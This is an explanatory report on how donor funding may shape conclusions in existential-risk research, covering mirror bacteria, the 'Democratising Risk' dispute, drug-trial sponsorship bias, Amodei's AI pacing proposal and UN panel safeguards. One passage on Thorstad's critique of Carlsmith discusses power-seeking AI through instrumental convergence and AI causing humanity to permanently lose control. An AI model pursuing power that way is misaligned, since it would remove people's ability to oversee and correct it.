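According to the manuscript's acknowledgements, Open Philanthropy lent staff to the working group and paid for work by Esvelt, Smith, Sebastian Oehm and Matthew Nicotra. It had also funded earlier work by Relman on the same subject. Open Philanthropy had thus funded five of the 38 authors, including half of the six-person group that drafted the text (Smith, Oehm and Relman).

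The J. Craig Venter Institute's web page *Risks of mirror bacteria* also lists Smith and Oehm among the key staff. It states that the institute and the staff involved received no funding related to the research, and does not mention that Open Philanthropy had paid two of those staff. Perhaps the institute meant only money that passed through its own accounts.

A funder can pay people to reach a particular conclusion and stop paying if they reach a different one. It can also choose the subject, find the specialists and pay for the meeting, but leave the specialists free to decide that the idea is nonsense. Open Philanthropy looks much more like the second kind of funder. The organisers asked the specialists to find the flaw in the argument, several of them badly wanted to find one, and the group published its reasoning so that others could keep looking.

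A funder can still have a large effect on what experts conclude by choosing the question, without telling anyone what to think. The National Science Foundation's meeting brought together people who build things to look for exciting ideas, and they left enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy helped bring together people who study disease and ecosystems and asked what could go wrong, and the group came away frightened. If Open Philanthropy had asked what mirror biology could do for patients, the group's article in *Science* might have given more than one paragraph to the benefits of mirror bacteria.

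A funder that looks for catastrophes will also find some that aren't real. Smith estimates that about 99 in 100 strange warnings come to nothing. Suppose a foundation examines 1,000 such warnings, of which ten describe real dangers. Its specialists confirm nine of the ten, but also wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50. Only about 15 per cent of the confirmed dangers would then be real. If a second review were equally accurate and wholly independent, about 77 per cent of the dangers confirmed by both would be real. Nobody knows the true error rates, but an outsider would learn much more from a separate review than from more signatures on the original one.

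Open Philanthropy also helped choose the guests. The author list shows who was persuaded, but not whether any participants remained unconvinced or who might have objected but wasn't invited. Smith now directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that several foundations, including Open Philanthropy under its new name, pay to study and reduce the danger. According to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, the fund has sponsored meetings on the subject. Its staff may be open-minded, but they would have less work if mirror bacteria turned out to be harmless.

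The foundations could deal with much of this by paying for a review and letting Zhu and Ellington choose its members. Before hearing from the others, each specialist could privately estimate the probability that the part of the argument they know best is correct. Open Philanthropy has already done something similar by paying critics of its views on AI.

Lentzos wants funders and journals to enforce a halt by refusing to support or publish work that leads towards mirror life. Funders would then help decide which experiments take place, as well as which questions specialists discuss. If they refused too much work, nobody could do the research that might prove the warning wrong. Adamala and her colleagues would still allow experiments on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, including ones that could test Derda's objection about glycans.

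## The dispute over "Democratising Risk": what funding does to researchers' judgment

Open Philanthropy influenced the study of mirror bacteria mainly by helping to choose the question and whom to invite. Three years before the mirror bacteria group published its warning, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk accused a few rich donors of having the same kind of influence over the whole study of existential risk. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that the field used unreliable methods and represented the values of very few people. Cremer then revealed that senior colleagues had warned them that such criticism might cost them funding.

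### What Cremer and Kemp objected to

They called the field's dominant outlook the techno-utopian approach, and attributed three beliefs to it:

- **Transhumanism:** it would be good for people to become, or give way to, enhanced or digital beings with better lives.
- **Total utilitarianism:** the best outcome is the one with the most well-being in total, whoever has it.
- **Strong longtermism:** in some situations at least, people ought to choose whatever is best for the very distant future.

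Few people hold all three. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the view that only results make an act right or wrong. Total utilitarianism is just one version of consequentialism. They acknowledge that an unpopular belief can be true, but they think it risky to rely on one when defining a danger to everybody.

Under Nick Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach the highest feasible level of technology. A billion years of fair, sustainable life without much technical progress would then belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Journalists have repeatedly reported Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, although it also covers futures in which people survive. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to estimate the chances of catastrophe and extinction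 separately from any judgment about which futures are worth having. Outsiders could then use the estimates even if they rejected a researcher's ethics.

"Democratising Risk" is weaker when it questions motives. It notes that Ord, who considers AI the largest risk, recommended research on making it safe rather than a halt, whereas people in the field are often willing to stop dangerous biology. It suggests that the difference may arise because techno-utopians want advanced AI, which is central to the future they hope for. But it could also come from a belief that governments can restrain a few laboratories more easily than a huge industry. The complaint is also out of date, because many people who worry about existential risk now campaign to slow or stop AI.

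### The warnings and the funders' replies

Cremer wrote in her forum post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021) that the paper went through 28 versions and roughly 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen because they would be sceptical. Some people tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending important funders. Senior scholars privately told Cremer and her co-author that anyone who criticised central figures in effective altruism might be unable to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. "We don't know if these concerns are warranted," Cremer wrote.

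Several grantmakers replied under the post. William MacAskill said he was sorry that the pair had had to worry, and offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants within the movement, also wanted to pay for critiques. Another grantmaker promised not to hold the paper against the pair or their institutions, and a fourth wrote that whoever had issued the warnings did not speak for Open Philanthropy. Some readers doubted that there had been much pressure. One asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined", and blamed the hostile reception mainly on the paper, which in this reader's view contained more assertion than argument.

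Cremer and the funders could all be telling the truth. A researcher who believes that a donor will take offence at criticism may keep quiet even if the donor would have welcomed it. The funders' promises probably helped a little, but rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down, so outsiders can't check whether a foundation kept its promise.

Cremer and Kemp are credible about what people told them, because they were criticising donors their own employers relied on. By their count, Open Philanthropy had given the Oxford institute more than $14 million, and Jaan Tallinn had co-founded the Cambridge one. It is much harder to establish how common the fear was. Unpublished criticism leaves no public record, so a shortage of critics could mean that people are afraid or that they mostly agree. An anonymous survey could measure how many researchers had ever dropped or softened a paper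 because of a funder, and compare those who depend on one donor with those who don't.

The discussion also covered whether funders have any duty to pay people who disagree with them. One commenter pointed out that a Christian foundation may surely prefer applicants who believe the Bible. The foundation can do so without wronging anyone, but an outsider learns very little when its scholars then announce that the Bible is true. An outsider learns just as little from predictions of catastrophe by researchers whose foundation pays only people who already expect one.

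### Pluralism and standards of evidence

The two institutes held a workshop on these disagreements in May 2023. Afterwards 18 researchers signed Futerman, Beard and colleagues' *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023), which argues that the evidence is too sparse to justify relying on any single approach. It says the field should therefore support several, and that the power to support them should not belong to "a few actors and funders". The signers included Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, so the complaint no longer came only from two junior researchers.

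Readers on the same forum found the statement vague. One wanted a list of the neglected views that deserved another look. Another suspected that the signers wanted more left-wing environmentalists but would not welcome supporters of Donald Trump. A commenter who knew the Cambridge centre well added that loud dissenters can crowd out quieter ones. These objections are reasonable. Supporting many approaches is sensible when nobody knows which will work, but the field also needs a way to tell which have failed, and the statement does not offer one.

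David Thorstad, a philosopher who also signed, is more concerned with the quality of the field's evidence. In his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he argues that the reasoning behind published estimates of catastrophe is often too weak to support the numbers. He criticises, for example, a report in which Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy at first put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent. The report relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for nearly any goal. Thorstad objects that even if this is true, an AI might not pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control, and that Carlsmith gives little argument for this further step.

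In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would be so extraordinary that predicting one requires very strong evidence. He thinks the hypothesis's main defenders have offered only brief arguments. He also gives reasons to doubt it, including that good ideas get harder to find. By one estimate, doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

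The dispute depends partly on how fast research gets harder. Suppose AI systems take 12 months to double their own research ability, and each doubling makes them work twice as fast. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before. If each needs three times as much, the second doubling takes 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows down. If each needs one and a half times as much, the second takes 9 months and the third takes 6.75, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

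A defender can reply that Thorstad had not measured this number either, so a confident denial would also lack evidence. METR's estimate that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests that some acceleration has begun, though it can't show how long that will last. A defender can add that conclusive evidence of an extinction risk may arrive too late to be useful. Thorstad has a good answer to this in mirror bacteria, which specialists analysed in detail before anyone could make them. His standard seems right for people who publish a probability or ask others to give up their work, but it is too demanding for someone only deciding whether to investigate a danger.

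Thorstad began this criticism while working at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which had received grants from Open Philanthropy, so evidently not everyone who depended on the foundation's money stayed silent.

### Four ways money can shape belief without dishonesty

A donor can change what a field believes even if every researcher in it is honest. The simplest way is to choose which questions to fund. According to Cremer and Kemp, by December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risks. Researchers who follow that money will learn a lot about AI and rather little about how several smaller disasters might combine. Their findings may all be true and still give readers a lopsided idea of the dangers.

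Hiring can greatly change the balance of opinion among an institute's staff even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of young researchers worry about AI and half don't. If the worried ones are twice as likely to apply to a safety institute, and the institute is one and a half times as likely to hire them, three-quarters of its staff will be worried. A survey of the staff would then show a large majority that resulted from who applied and who was hired.

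Money also affects what people publish, as the senior scholars' advice to Cremer and Kemp shows. The effect will usually be less visible than an attempt to stop a paper. For example, an author might cut a sentence about a donor, or a colleague might suggest a gentler title. Each change may improve the paper, but readers never see the version the author would have published without worrying about funding.

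Finally, funders help determine who advises governments, because officials look for people with time, staff and a reputation in the field. The OECD's profile of Holden Karnofsky lists him as a member of its expert group on the future of AI. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, and he probably knows as much about the debate as anyone the OECD could have asked. But an official who consults him and three people whose salaries Open Philanthropy pays may hear much the same view from all four.

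How much this matters depends on whether researchers can find money elsewhere. According to *Holden Karnofsky*, a page in the EA Crux Project's wiki, the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has given $336 million to AI safety, or about 60 per cent of external funding. That share is rough and presumably excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety research. A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of all funders' shares. A 60 per cent share alone contributes 0.36, so the field is at least as concentrated as one with 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8, equal funders. An applicant whom Coefficient Giving turns down therefore has few other funders to try.

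### The evidence from drug trials

Nobody has measured how funding affects conclusions about existential risk, but researchers have studied its effects in medicine for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The paper is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

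| How often studies reported | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product worked | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

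If 50 in 100 independently funded studies find that a product works, about 64 in 100 company-sponsored studies will. The result on harms could easily be due to chance. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) quotes the senior author, Lisa Bero, saying the review provides "definitive evidence" of bias. The review itself is more cautious, and rates the evidence as moderate for findings on whether products work and low for overall conclusions.

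Sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received the real treatment). A reader who checked only these measures would have missed the bias. Companies can get favourable results in other ways, such as comparing their drug with a weak rival. Some of the difference could also have a cause other than bias, if companies mostly pay for trials of products that already look promising.

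The figure of 1.27 does not tell a reader how far to discount a sponsored study. Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent studies reach a favourable result for 60 per cent of those that work and 20 per cent of those that don't. Sponsorship could raise the average rate by the same factor of 1.27 in very different ways:

| Who paid for the study | Favourable if the drug works | Favourable if it does not | Likelihood ratio |
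|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sponsor | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Company, with both rates raised equally | 76% | 25% | 3 |
| Company, with only false positives raised | 60% | 42% | 1.4 |

In the second row, a favourable study is as informative as before, but in the third it has lost most of its value as evidence. Readers would need to know which row is closer to the truth, and they can't work that out from the review's overall ratios.

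Applying these results to existential risk is harder still. A drug company makes money when its product looks good. A donor who pays for research on extinction gets no such return, and may be relieved to hear that the danger is small. But drug researchers can count the patients who recover or die, while a researcher who estimates the risk from AI has to use judgment at nearly every step. The review found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others, which suggests that interpretation leaves room for bias. Research on existential risk consists mostly of interpretation, so the effect could be larger there than in medicine. Funding could also bias researchers towards alarm when the money comes from a worried foundation, and towards reassurance when it comes from an AI company.

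### Dario Amodei and "regulatory capture"

AI companies and their investors pay for research and politics too. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, to which Tallinn and other donors contributed. Two years later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

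On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive outlined a proposed American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). It would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, and a way of governing the overall pace of AI development. It would also limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI, by making them wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

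David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies get the government to write rules that suit them. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote him as arguing that the rules impose fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot. If compliance costs $10 million a year, for example, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and all of it for one that takes in $10 million.

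Sacks had made a related complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies had already passed that threshold by 2024, so if it stayed fixed, it would cover more of them as computing gets cheaper. Congress could deal with this by raising the threshold over time.

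Amodei has an interest in a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for one that September. A company that is ahead may gain if everybody has to slow down together. The accusation did not surprise Amodei, who had already mentioned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation got it accused of regulatory capture.

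A speaker's interest in a claim gives listeners a reason to rely less on the speaker's word, but it doesn't make the claim false. The interest matters most when listeners have no other evidence. If Amodei describes what an unreleased model can do, or how much revenue Anthropic gave up for safety, outsiders mostly have to take his word for it, so his stake in the company should make them want an outside check. His argument that companies should have to assess dangerous systems before releasing them doesn't depend on his word, and it might be right even if he makes a fortune from it. Rules can both protect the public and burden small companies, as drug approval rules do.

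Listeners can also compare the plan with what a company seeking protection would want. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect an AI company from being sued for carelessness. Large companies usually want a single national rule and less exposure to lawsuits, so both provisions count against Sacks's theory. The waiting period is harder to interpret because it would delay Anthropic but also keep a rival from using one breakthrough to overtake it.

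Others criticised the plan as too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls it a step in the right direction but wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, one of the groups recommended for funding from Tallinn, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. If opinions simply followed money, a group with that backing would be unlikely to ask Anthropic to stop.

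Sacks also has an interest in the dispute, since he made his career as a venture capitalist and the startups he defends are the kind of company venture capitalists invest in. As with the physicists and their colliders, almost everyone who understands the subject has something to gain or lose, so a reader who ignored all of them would have very little information.

### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, edited a forum post to state that she owned significant equity in the company, and added that she had equity in OpenAI. He did not give the amount because he thought readers did not need it. Readers know to be careful, but they still have to guess how much to discount what he says.

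Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. They exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

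Funding from several sources reduces the power of any one donor. Suppose each funder has a 60 per cent chance of rejecting a good but unwelcome project. The project has a 40 per cent chance of getting money if there is one funder, but a 78 per cent chance if there are three that decide independently. Having several funders would also have protected researchers who lost their grants when FTX collapsed. Cremer wanted to break up the big funding bodies, but most are private foundations, and nobody has an obvious right to divide them. New donors would help only if they did not all take advice from the same people.

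A funder can also pay for adversarial review, in which critics look for mistakes in a piece of work. Open Philanthropy did this with its essay contest, and MacAskill and EA Funds offered to do it after Cremer's post. As in the mirror bacteria case, the result would be more convincing if an opponent picked the critics. The funder should also agree in advance to publish whatever the critics write.

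The United Nations has tried to build safeguards into its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which summarises research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and United Nations employees cannot join. Companies and foundations may donate to the panel, but the donations must be public.

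More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel, according to the United Nations' FAQ. The Secretary-General recommended 19 women and 21 men from universities, companies, civil society and engineering. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, and that the United States thought the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained and worried that an expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest.

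These rules should prevent one government or company from filling the panel with its own people. They do less to address the problem that Cremer and Kemp described. The resolution does not specify which conflicts would disqualify a candidate or require the United Nations to publish members' disclosures. The limit on affiliations applies to employers but not funders, so forty researchers from forty universities could all depend on the same foundation.

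In March the members elected Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio helps run LawZero, a nonprofit safety laboratory whose early backers included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. This is weak evidence of bias, because Bengio was famous and already worried about AI before they backed the laboratory. But a government that hears from the panel, from Tallinn and from a researcher with an Open Philanthropy grant should know about the connection before it counts them as three separate sources. The United Nations could reveal such connections by asking each panel member to list who funded their research in the past five years and publishing the answers.
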